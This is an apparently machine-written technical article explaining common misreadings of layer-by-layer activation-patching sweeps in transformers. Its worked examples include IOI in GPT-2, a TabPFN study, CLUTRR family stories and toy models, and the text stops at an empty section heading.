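# Pitfalls in interpreting layerwise residual stream patching sweeps

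## The residual stream, activation patching and how a layer sweep is run

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the internal values (activations) from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

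Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. A transformer processes its input in a stack of layers. A layer sweep patches each layer in turn, from first to last, and plots the effect against depth. It takes little compute. Much of the plot's shape follows from the transformer architecture, whatever the particular model has learned. The plots look easy to read, so a reader who does not know the architecture can easily mistake its effects for a discovery about the model.

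### The residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, its embedding. It then keeps one running vector for each token position, and each layer adds its results to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

Every layer has two sublayers: attention, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Let $h_i^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out the rescaling that each sublayer applies to its input, one layer does this:

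$$a_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1})$$

$$h_i^{\ell} = a_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(a_i^{\ell})$$

The starting value $h_i^{0}$ is the embedding. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

The MLP at position $i$ takes in only $a_i^{\ell}$, so it acts on each position separately. Attention at position $i$ takes in the states of positions 1 to $i$, so it is the only sublayer that moves information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. In a LessWrong tutorial on patching, StefanHex pictures the positions as lanes side by side with the layers running down the page, so information can travel right and down but never left or up. If the second word of a sentence affects the prediction after the tenth, attention has to carry that influence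 across at some layer.

Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so the state at any layer is the embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far at that position. The effects of changes to the stream need not add up in the same way. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that a change at one layer alters the input of every later sublayer, and those sublayers respond nonlinearly. Researchers therefore have to run the rest of the model to find a patch's effect, because they can't determine it from the patched vector alone.

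### Two prompts and one patch

The standard worked example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model sees "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, does this well: across 100,000 such sentences it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (Wang and colleagues went on to trace the behaviour to particular attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention sublayer; the section on path patching describes them.)

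A patching experiment needs a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. Here, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The run on the original sentence is called the clean run, and the one on the altered sentence is called the corrupted run.

The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A value of +3 means the model gives "Mary" about twenty times the probability of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to others, partly because parts of the model that raise the logits of names in general don't affect it. Probabilities are harder to interpret because the same +2 on a logit can add one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting probability.

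Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. Switching the whole input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one then moves the output by 6. This is the total effect, a term that Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, take from the statistics of causal mediation. Now run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one internal state with its value from the clean run, and suppose the logit difference comes out at +1.5. Recovery is the share of the total effect that the patch achieved:

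$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it had the same effect on the logit difference as replacing the whole prompt. Values below 0 and above 1 also occur. A value near 0.5 can be misleading when the two runs mirror each other like this, because a patch that only destroyed the model's ability to tell the names apart would bring the logit difference to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of problem and advise checking the two logits separately.

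Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, as above, is called denoising, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run is called noising. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the clean answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If either one is enough, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, while noising A alone has no effect because B is still clean.

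*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model handles a comparison task, reports something like the first case. Writing a single head's clean output into a corrupted residual stream had almost no effect unless the experimenters also restored the preceding layer's state at the same position.

The clean state patched in during denoising contains the results of all the clean computation that produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the head still processes the wrong words. A layer sweep can therefore show high recovery at a deep layer even if all the important computation happened earlier.

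### The sweep as a procedure

The full experiment is short:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache the residual stream at every layer and position. Record the logit difference.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record its logit difference.
3. Choose a layer and a position. Run the corrupted prompt again, and when the computation reaches that layer, overwrite the residual stream at that position with the cached clean vector. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
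4. Compute the recovery.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position, and plot the results as a heat map, or as a curve if only one position is of interest.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position holds corresponding words in both.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a widely used patching library, runs this sweep on GPT-2 small with 15-token IOI prompts, which takes 12 × 15 = 180 patched runs. The eight prompts form four pairs, and each prompt serves as the corrupted version of its partner, so the average logit differences are equal and opposite, at +3.55 clean and −3.55 corrupted. In the early layers, nearly all the recovery comes from patching the second mention of the subject, the one word that differs between paired prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, it shifts to the final token, where the model makes its prediction.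 Patching elsewhere has almost no effect.

The notebook patches the state that enters each layer, whereas Tanyel and Ayvaz label a state by the layer that outputs it, so the same event can appear one layer apart in two plots.

### Three experiments that share a name

Papers use "patching layer L" for at least three different interventions.

| What the patch overwrites at layer L | What still comes from the corrupted run |
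|---|---|
| The whole state at all positions | None of the states that later layers take in |
| The whole state at one position | The states at every other position |
| The output of one component (a head or an MLP, say) | Everything the other components have added, at every position |

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, use "layer-level patching" to mean patching all positions. They report about 100% recovery at every layer, which the architecture guarantees, as the next section shows. *Test, then Route* (2026) also patches one layer at a time, but copies only the vector at the last token. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, a study of how models process good and bad news, describes replacing "the corrupted residual stream at layer l". This could mean patching every position or only one, and the two can give very different curves.

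Patching a whole state differs just as much from patching a component. A whole-state patch at layer 9 copies everything the model has added at that position so far, while a patch of layer 9's attention output copies only what that layer's attention added. In the IOI notebook, whole-state patching at the second subject recovers nearly the full effect through the early layers, yet patching the MLP outputs in those layers has little effect, except for the very first, which the notebook treats as an extension of the embedding. The state at layer 5 scores highly because it still holds the information that the word is "John", and it would do so even if layer 5 had added nothing useful.

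### The corrupted prompt sets the question

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two runs. In the IOI pair, the sentences are identical up to the comma and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the states at "Mary", "and" and the first "John" are the same in both runs at every layer. Patching there replaces a vector with an identical one, so recovery is exactly zero. The model still needs the first clause to name Mary, but the sweep can't show this because the experimenter held those words fixed.

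*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) ran a sweep on the same model and task with a different corruption, and got a different map. The prompts in each pair had the same structure but different names, so "Mary and John … John" would become "Alice and Bob … Bob". The indirect object's position shows positive recovery throughout the network, where the other experiment necessarily showed none. The final token does not become active until layers 10 and 11. With this corruption, the sweep tests which names are in the prompt rather than which of two names appears twice.

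The subject's position in Munigety's map shows strongly negative recovery in the early layers, which fades by the middle of the network. Munigety interprets this as a sign of heads that suppress the repeated name, but there is a simpler explanation at the very start of the network. Patching one position before the first layer runs is the same as swapping one word of the prompt. Here the swap puts a single "John" into a sentence that is otherwise about Alice and Bob and doesn't mention Mary, and the model tends to predict a name that appears once. This can raise the score of "John" and lower the logit difference without any suppression.

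Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of changing the words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, patching MLP outputs in windows of five layers. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible with swapped words. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on ordinary text, and they recommend swapping words.

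### What people conclude from the curve

Researchers run sweeps first because they take the least compute to narrow a search. The resulting coarse map of layers and positions shows where to use finer tools. Researchers usually infer that the model performs the relevant computation at a layer where recovery rises or peaks. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* places the model's read-out at layer 20 because recovery at the last token increases most there, from 0.09 to 0.55. Venkatesh takes the layer with the largest effect to be where the emotional signal is "most causally concentrated", and concludes that three small models process bad news at 14–27% of their depth and good news at 53–66%.

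*Attribution Patching*, an Alignment Forum post that discusses the IOI sweep, says the heat map shows only where the information about the second subject is, not what the model does with it. GPT-2 small might check at the second subject's position whether the name is a repeat, then pass the result to the final token. Or it might pass the name itself to the final token and check there. The map would show the same shift at layers 7 and 8 in both cases.

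## Patching every position of a layer: a TabPFN study and a curve fixed at 100%

TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that works on tables of numbers instead of text. Given a set of labelled rows, it predicts the labels of other rows in one pass, with no further training. Gupta and colleagues studied which of its parts carry out which computations. When they patched every position of a layer at once, they got about 100% recovery at each of the model's 18 layers. They describe this as "consistent with a highly distributed representation", in which the information needed for a correct prediction survives throughout the network.

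Patching every position of a layer gives the same flat line at 100% in any transformer, including one with random weights. The line therefore can't show whether TabPFN's computation is distributed.

### What the TabPFN study did

The sweep used a small artificial task in which each row of the table holds three random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its label is $a \cdot b + c$. The corrupted input has different values of $b$. TabPFN outputs a number, so the recovery formula uses the predicted value instead of the logit difference.

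The model represents each row as several blocks, one for the label and the others for groups of features. Each layer has one attention sublayer that moves information between the blocks of a row and another that moves it between rows. The residual stream at a given layer is a grid with one 192-number vector for every block of every row, and the patch overwrote the entire grid.

This sweep is a small part of the study, whose main claims concern the attention heads that move information between blocks. Each layer has three of them. Gupta and colleagues tested these heads by patching one head's output at a time and by ablation, which removes a component's contribution and measures how far the prediction moves. On the $a \cdot b + c$ task, ablating one head at layer 0 moved the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as any other head at any layer. On a harder task with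 50 features, the same head's largest effect was almost the same size but came at layer 16.

The architecture doesn't fix the outcome of patching one head or a single block, because either patch leaves the rest of the grid as it was. For example, patching only what attention wrote to the label block gave near-zero recovery in the early layers, rising to about 100% at the last one. The head and block results should therefore be judged on their own evidence. If anything, a head with a large effect at one layer suggests specialisation, which would fit poorly with a "highly distributed" representation if the flat line were evidence of one.

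### Why the line is flat

Write $H^{\ell} = (h_1^{\ell}, \dots, h_n^{\ell})$ for the states of all $n$ positions after layer $\ell$. Layer $\ell+1$ computes $H^{\ell+1}$ from $H^{\ell}$, its own weights, and a few things that are the same in both runs, such as the position indices and the attention mask (the rule for which positions can attend to which). Every later layer does likewise. All the remaining layers together therefore amount to one fixed function $F_\ell$ that turns $H^{\ell}$ into the output:

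$$z_{\text{clean}} = F_\ell(H^{\ell}_{\text{clean}}), \qquad z_{\text{corrupted}} = F_\ell(H^{\ell}_{\text{corrupted}})$$

The patch replaces $H^{\ell}_{\text{corrupted}}$ with $H^{\ell}_{\text{clean}}$ before the remaining layers run. So

$$z_{\text{patched}} = F_\ell(H^{\ell}_{\text{clean}}) = z_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}}{z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}} = 1$$

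The argument holds for any weights, as long as the two runs have different outputs, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. Every logit matches the clean run, so any other sensible measure would also show full recovery.

Recovery is 100% at both ends of the network. After the first layer, the clean state is still close to the raw table, and the remaining 17 layers do nearly all the work. After the last layer, the clean state already contains the finished prediction. A network that did all its work in layer 7 and passed its states along unchanged everywhere else would produce the same curve.

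The published reading is partly right, in that each layer's full state holds enough information to determine the prediction. This is true of any network built as a stack of layers, because later layers receive information only from that state.

### Complete cuts and their conditions

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a general version of this result. They define a cut as a set of states that fixes the output, given the inputs that both runs share. They call a cut complete if it is one of two kinds:

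- all positions of one layer;
- the readout, meaning the last layer's output at the last position, which only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits follow.

Patching a complete cut moves the output by exactly the total effect. The identity holds for every pair of prompts, not just on average. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace it to causal mediation analysis, where it corresponds to an effect that passes entirely through one set of intermediate variables. (They use it to judge methods that learn which part of a state to copy, which a later section takes up.)

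For the readout the proof is even shorter, since the only remaining steps read that one vector. Cutting across a whole layer needs more conditions:

- The two prompts have the same length, with corresponding positions lined up and the same padding. Otherwise the position indices or the attention mask differ between the runs, and some of the difference reaches the output without passing through the patched states.
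- Each layer reads only the states that the previous layer produced. An encoder–decoder model breaks this condition, because every decoder layer also reads the encoder's output. Patching all the decoder's positions would leave the corrupted encoder output in place.

Runs must also be deterministic, with random dropout, for example, switched off. The second condition can be broken by accident during text generation, because models often save time by storing the attention keys and values of earlier tokens and reusing them for later ones. If the patched run reuses keys and values stored by the corrupted run, the patch doesn't change them, even if the code appears to overwrite a whole layer.

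The TabPFN experiment appears to meet the conditions. Changing $b$ doesn't change the table's shape, and the proof doesn't require a left-to-right order, which TabPFN lacks. The identity predicts exactly 100%, apart from rounding error, which is consistent with the "about 100%" that Gupta and colleagues report.

### The final layer as a sanity check

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, got the same kind of result and recognised it. The paper is mainly about a different technique, but an appendix reports patching in Mamba-130M, a 24-layer language model that uses a recurrent mechanism instead of attention. Jiang fine-tuned it on two tasks: tracking whether a string of bits so far contains an odd or even number of ones (parity), and tracking how deeply brackets are nested (Dyck-2). The fine-tuned models give an answer at every position, so Jiang patched the state at one position in the middle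 of the sequence, using 200 pairs of inputs for each of four training runs.

| Task | Patch after | Recovery | Accuracy after patch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | second-to-last layer | 0.975 ± 0.044 | 96.62% | 99.37% |
| Parity | last layer | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 99.37% | 99.37% |
| Dyck-2 | second-to-last layer | 0.984 ± 0.007 | 96.88% | 97.50% |
| Dyck-2 | last layer | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 97.50% | 97.50% |

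After the last layer, the chosen position feeds only the final normalisation and the output head, so patching it is a complete readout cut. Jiang says patching there "trivially" gives full recovery and treats the value as a check on the procedure. The accuracies also agree, as they should if the patch fully reproduces the clean output.

The second-to-last layer is the informative one because the last layer can still bring in corrupted information from earlier positions. The result shows that the last layer brings in little that changes the answer, but it doesn't show where the model computed the parity or the nesting depth.

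### Patching some of the positions

Most published sweeps patch one position at a time. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this a partial cut because the output also depends on the other positions, so recovery need not be 1. In one of their examples, two versions of a movie review differ in an adjective and a verb. At an early layer, patching the state at either word alone moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

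Patching only some of a layer's positions can also recover more than 100% of the total effect, because a state assembled from two runs can push the output further than either run does. On a similar sentiment task in Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb positions restored 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. Pythia-410m was the only one of seven models to exceed 100%, but the excess was larger than sampling error would explain.

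At any one layer, there is an exact relation between denoising some positions and noising the rest. Split the positions into a set $A$ and its complement $B$. Denoising $A$ and noising $B$ leave the model with the same layer: clean at $A$, corrupted at $B$. The remaining layers can't tell which run the experimenter started from, so both give the same output, $z_{\text{mixed}}$. Define the loss from noising as the share of the total effect that it removes. Then

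$$\text{recovery}(A) + \text{loss}(B) = \frac{z_{\text{mixed}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}}{z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}} + \frac{z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{mixed}}}{z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}} = 1$$

So the recovery from denoising a set of positions $A$ is 1 minus the loss from noising all the other positions, $B$. If $A$ contains every position, $B$ is empty and the loss is 0, so the curve is flat at 100%.

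The identity pairs each set of positions with its complement. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, a position is necessary exactly to the extent that all the other positions together are insufficient. This is consistent with their statement that denoising and noising are "usually not complements of each other", because there they are comparing the two methods on the same activations. If one position carries everything the answer depends on, restoring it recovers the whole effect and corrupting it loses the whole effect, so the two fractions add up to 2. For a position that doesn't matter, they add up to 0.

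A sweep that noises one position at a time therefore gives the same information as a sweep that denoises all positions but one, so running both is redundant. Denoising one position at a time is a different experiment, and it does not test necessity.

The relation also applies to the Pythia result, where denoising the adjective and verb recovered about 120%. Noising every other position in the clean run must therefore give a loss of about −20%, which means the corrupted states would make the model favour the clean answer more strongly than it does on the clean prompt.

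The identity applies only to whole states at a single layer. It fails for individual components such as heads, because each head adds its output to the residual stream. That stream is corrupted if we denoise one head, but clean if we instead noise all the other heads in that layer.

### A full recovery taken for a bug

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, found a nearly flat curve at full recovery and drew a conclusion opposite to that of the TabPFN study. Marín wrote 300 factual questions on finance, medicine and transport, each with a correct and an incorrect one-token answer. The model processed each question followed by one of the two answers. For each layer, Marín copied the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect run and measured how much of the correct token's logit this restored. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across questions,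 alongside the values implied by the identity.

| Model | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.01 ± 0.97 | −0.05 ± 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 ± 0.97 | 0.16 ± 0.96 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 1.13 ± 0.80 | 1.01 ± 0.89 |
| Any model, by the identity | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 |

Marín excludes the StableLM-2 result as an invalid patch and treats the values for the other two models as a null result. No single layer restores the correct token in either model, so the experiment gives no evidence that the rejection of wrong answers happens in one place.

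The paper doesn't specify which positions the experiment patched, but under its stated design the identity applies as long as the patch includes the answer token. The two runs differ only in that token, which comes last, so the states at all earlier positions match, as they do before the changed word in the IOI pair. Patching the last position alone is therefore a complete cut, with the same effect as patching every position.

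So a correct implementation would give a recovery of exactly 1 at every layer, for every question and in all three models. The excluded model comes closest to this. If the patch had missed the answer token, recovery would be exactly 0 for every question. That doesn't fit the LLaMA-2 result either, because its mean is near 0 but its standard deviation is almost 1.

Marín rejects the StableLM-2 values for two reasons. One is that a patch at the first layer can't supply the later computation that produces the answer, but the remaining layers carry out that computation on the patched state. The other is that recovery can't legitimately exceed 1. It can at a partial cut, as the Pythia result shows, but at a complete cut it must equal 1. The StableLM-2 mean of 1.38 on one group of questions therefore does reveal a fault somewhere. The identity explains a flat line at 1.0, but not a mean of 1.38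 or a spread of 0.8 between questions.

The paper offers a plausible cause. StableLM-2's code stores its layers under a different name from the other models', and Marín says this misaligned the cached states, so the patch inserted nearly finished states at every layer. Marín considers the code for LLaMA-2 and Mistral validated, but their values are even further from 1.

The runs may also have differed from the stated design. The sample questions in the paper's appendix have answers a sentence or more long, such as "Drive. You need the car at the car wash." If the patched runs contained answers like these, the runs differed at several positions and often in length, so the identity would not apply. Either way, the null result doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. The experiment as described gives 1 at every layer, regardless of where the model processes the facts.

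### Using the flat line to test code

An experiment with a known answer is a good test of the code that runs it. Patching software has to find the right tensor in someone else's model, save it, and write it back at the same point in another run. Mistakes often produce no error message. Jiang describes two such mistakes. A Mamba layer returns its own output and the accumulated stream separately, and code that saves only the stream gets a state one layer too early. This state differs from the true one by about 31% of the true state's norm in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. In the GPT-NeoX code, which the Pythia models use, the last entry in the standard list of hidden states has already gone through the final normalisation, so it is the wrong state to write when patching the last layer.

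Three checks follow from the identities:

1. Denoise all positions, at each layer in turn. Every logit should match the clean run.
2. Overwrite the corrupted run's states with saved copies of themselves. Every logit should match the corrupted run.
3. Choose some of the positions, denoise them, and separately noise all the others at the same layer. The two outputs should match each other.

The first check exposes both mistakes that Jiang describes. The second guards against code that passes the first for the wrong reason, such as by running the clean prompt when it should run the corrupted one. The third tests the selection of positions, which a patch of the whole layer can't do because it overwrites every position.

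The comparison needs a tight tolerance because an error in the code may change the answer only slightly. For example, a state saved one layer too early makes the patched run skip a layer, which may have little effect in a deep network. At a complete cut, a recovery of 0.97 means that the code is wrong or that some of the corrupted input is reaching the output by a route the patch doesn't cover, even though 0.97 would look fine on a plot.

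## Patching one position at a time: family stories and the movement of information

Patching one position leaves the other positions in that layer unchanged, so recovery can vary across layers and depend on what the model has learned. The architecture still fixes where the recovery curve starts and ends. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) ran such sweeps in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* to test whether language models use more of their layers on harder problems.

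Their problems are short family stories from a test generator called CLUTRR. Each sentence states one family relation, and the model has to work out how the people at the two ends of the chain are related. One story reads "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The prompt then ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the next word should be "daughter". This story has two steps, or hops. The researchers generated stories of 2 to 10 hops without distracting sentences, so the number of hops sets the difficulty. Every answer is a single token, so the model has to produce it in one pass.

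The study covers 29 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. Patching took too much compute to run on all of them. Patching one story requires a separate run for each combination of layer, position and relation word that the experimenters replace, so a five-hop story of 60 tokens in a 40-layer model takes 12,000 runs.

For the patching experiment, the researchers started from stories that mention only brothers and sisters, where the answer is "brother" or "sister". They changed one relation word, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the right answer became "uncle" or "aunt". They used the original story for the clean run and the altered story for the corrupted run. They used up to 30 stories for each model and length, and kept only stories in which the change altered the model's top prediction, whether or not that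 prediction was correct.

### Both ends of the curve

Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in the embedding of the changed word. Patching that embedding makes the corrupted run identical to the clean one, so recovery is 1. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the last token alone, so patching the changed word's position has no effect and recovery is 0.

The last token has the opposite curve. It is the same token in both prompts (the "'s" of "Michael's"), so patching its embedding changes nothing. After the last layer, the model's prediction depends only on the state at this position, so patching it recovers the whole effect.

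| Position | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word | 1 | 0 |
| The last token | 0 | 1 |
| Any token between them | 0 | 0 |
| Any token before the changed word | 0 | 0 |

For tokens before the changed word, recovery is also 0 at every layer in between. A token between the changed word and the last token can have a hump in the middle of its curve if it holds the information for some of the layers in between.

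Curth and colleagues point out both of the 1s in this table. The values hold for any weights, as long as the two outputs differ, so even a network with random weights gives a curve that falls from 1 to 0 at the changed word and one that rises from 0 to 1 at the last token. The architecture guarantees most of what a plot of these curves shows, even though their crossing somewhere in the middle looks like information flowing through the model. The weights determine only the shape of each curve between its endpoints.

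### What changes from one layer to the next

The rise at the last token has an exact interpretation because earlier tokens can't attend to the last one. Patching the last token therefore leaves every earlier position in its corrupted state throughout the run.

Patching the last token after layer $\ell$ differs from patching it after layer $\ell+1$ only in what the attention sublayer of layer $\ell+1$ reads from the earlier positions. With the patch after layer $\ell$, layer $\ell+1$ starts from the last token's clean state, but its attention reads corrupted states from the earlier positions. With the patch after layer $\ell+1$, the last token gets the state that layer $\ell+1$ computed in the clean run, where attention read clean states from those positions. In both cases, every layer after $\ell+1$ reads corrupted states from the earlier positions.

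Let $z(m)$ be the output when the last token attends to clean earlier positions in layers 1 to $m$ and to corrupted ones in all later layers. With $L$ layers in total, $z(0)$ is the corrupted output and $z(L)$ is the clean output. Patching the last token after layer $\ell$ gives exactly $z(\ell)$, so the step in recovery $R$ is

$$R(\ell+1) - R(\ell) = \frac{z(\ell+1) - z(\ell)}{z(L) - z(0)}$$

The steps add up to 1 because the endpoints are 0 and 1. The curve never falls if and only if no step is negative.

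At the changed word, the same reasoning runs in reverse. A patch after layer $\ell$ means that later tokens read the corrupted word in layers 1 to $\ell$ and the clean word from then on. Each further layer takes away one clean reading, and the curve falls by whatever that reading contributed. (This is exact when only one word differs, since the changed word itself attends only to words that both prompts share.)

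The size of a step depends on the order of the layers. Suppose the last token reads something relevant at layer 5 and again at layer 12. If the correct output requires both readings, the curve stays flat at layer 5, because the later reading is still corrupted, and the whole rise comes at layer 12. If either reading is enough, the whole rise comes at layer 5. A large step therefore shows that one layer's attention made a difference once the earlier layers had read clean states, but not that the other layers' attention was irrelevant.

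### What the family stories show about depth

In the pretrained models, recovery at the changed word dropped at earlier layers in longer stories, especially for words in the middle of the chain. Recovery at the last token also began to rise earlier on average. Curth and colleagues conclude that the models generally use more layers to move information between tokens when the chain is longer. The fixed endpoints can't produce this result, because they are the same for stories of every length.

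When the researchers repeated the experiment on stories with more varied relations, the drop at the changed word again came earlier in longer stories, but the rise at the last token did not. GPT-2 large showed neither pattern even on the sibling stories. Its drop did not come earlier in longer stories, and the information reached the last token later.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either updating every weight or training only small additions to the attention sublayers (LoRA). In both cases, relation words between the changed word and the last token now also showed recovery. The models had learned to combine relations as they came up in the story, before the question at the end. The fully fine-tuned models had a much wider band of layers in which recovery was low at both the changed word and the last token. The researchers take the width of this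 band as a measure of how many layers a model uses to mix information across tokens.

That measure makes sense if the effects of different positions add up, so that the recoveries of all positions at one layer sum to 1 and any recovery missing from the two end positions must come from other positions. But low recovery at both ends could also mean that part of the information has reached the last token while the rest is still at the changed word. If the answer depends on both parts, patching either position alone will fail, even if no other token holds any of the information. For the fine-tuned models, the recovery at intermediate words makes the mixing explanation the more likely one.

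The direction of the patch mattered too. In the fine-tuned models, restoring "brother" in a story that had been changed to "uncle" worked much less well than restoring "uncle" in a story changed to "brother". The researchers found that these models attend more to words like "uncle", probably because a sibling in the chain usually leaves the answer unchanged. By the layer where the patch is applied, later tokens already carry information from "uncle", whereas they would carry little from "brother". Both directions use the same two stories and the same weights, so the curve depends on the prompts and the patch direction as well as the model.

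The study's recovery formula replaces every negative value with 0, so the plots cannot show negative recovery. The curves are also averages over stories. If recovery jumps from 0 to 1 at one layer in each story, but that layer varies between stories, the average rises gradually. A gradual curve is therefore weak evidence that any one story is processed gradually.

### Curves that overshoot

Recovery at the last token doesn't have to increase with depth, even though the clean state there contains more and more of the finished computation. Suppose the changed word carries a number $x$, which is 0 in the corrupted prompt and 1 in the clean one. Two attention heads at the last token read $x$ from the changed word's position. The head at layer 5 adds $10x$ to the output and the head at layer 9 adds $-4x$, so the clean output is 6 and the corrupted output is 0.

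| Patch | Output, last token patched | Recovery | Output, changed word patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Between layers 5 and 9 | 10 | 1.67 | −4 | −0.67 |
| After layer 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A patch at the last token between the two heads restores the first head's clean contribution, but the second head then reads the corrupted word and subtracts nothing, so the output overshoots to 1.67. This peak occurs because the later head normally counteracts the earlier one, and it doesn't show that the model represents the answer most strongly there. The fall to 1 isn't a loss of information either, since the last token's state after layer 9 contains all of it.

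At the changed word, recovery dips to −0.67 before returning to 0. If the formula cut off negative values, as it does in the family stories, the curve would simply drop from 1 to 0 and wouldn't show the second head's effect.

The Pythia-410m result from the previous section, a recovery of just over 120% at layers 14 and 15, is a real case of overshoot, though at the changed words rather than the last token. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the adjective and the verb, the only words that differ, so recovery starts at exactly 100% at the embeddings and has to fall to 0 by the end of the network. A toy model with the signs of the two heads exchanged behaves similarly. If an early head adds $-0.2x$ and a later one adds $1.2x$, recovery at the changed word goes 1, 1.2, 0. In Pythia-410m, whatever the rest of the sentence had picked up from the two words by layer 15 lowered, on balance, support for the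 clean answer. The patch removes that effect by leaving the rest of the sentence corrupted.

### MLPs leave no mark on the curve

Every step in the curve comes from attention, because an MLP's only input is the state at its own position. If the experimenter patches in the clean value of $a_i^{\ell}$, the state at position $i$ just before the MLP, the MLP computes its clean output. The state after the layer is then the clean $h_i^{\ell}$, the same as if the experimenter had patched $h_i^{\ell}$ directly. No information moves between positions between these two points, so the rest of the run and the recovery are identical.

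*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* notes this equivalence for its own patches, where replacing the whole state before the MLP gives the same result as replacing it at the end of the layer. Pythia models run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so they have no midpoint to patch. The formula for the step still applies to them, and its two runs differ only in what attention reads.

An MLP could therefore do all the difficult work at some layer and the curve would stay flat there. Consider two toy models that both output the square of a digit in the prompt:

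- Model A squares the digit with the MLP of layer 1, at the digit's own position. Attention in layer 2 copies the square to the last token.
- Model B copies the digit itself to the last token with attention in layer 2. The MLP of layer 3 squares it there.

The clean prompt contains a 3 and the corrupted prompt a 2, so the outputs are 9 and 4.

| Patch after | Digit's position, A | Digit's position, B | Last token, A | Last token, B |
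|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two models have identical curves at both positions, although one does its arithmetic before the transfer and the other after it. More prompts wouldn't distinguish them, because the curves agree for every pair of digits with different squares. Patching only the MLP outputs would, and the next section covers a well-known experiment of that kind. Curth and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate states to see what they would predict. An MLP can change that prediction, so the logit lens can detect its effect. However, the lens measures what someone can decode from a state, not how the rest of the network uses it.

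The number-comparison study shows that, in a real model, the jump can occur several layers after the computation and at a different position. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* finds that when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct names the largest of three numbers, it compares them in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15, at the positions of the numbers themselves. The strongest evidence comes from the two-number version of the task, where freezing just 12 neurons in those MLPs greatly weakened the effect of patching the numbers' representation. At layer 20, an attention head then moves the result to the last token. The last-token jump mentioned earlier (from 0.09 to 0.55) reflects this transfer, but could easily be mistaken for the comparison, which happens about five layers earlier.

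### Dating the transfer

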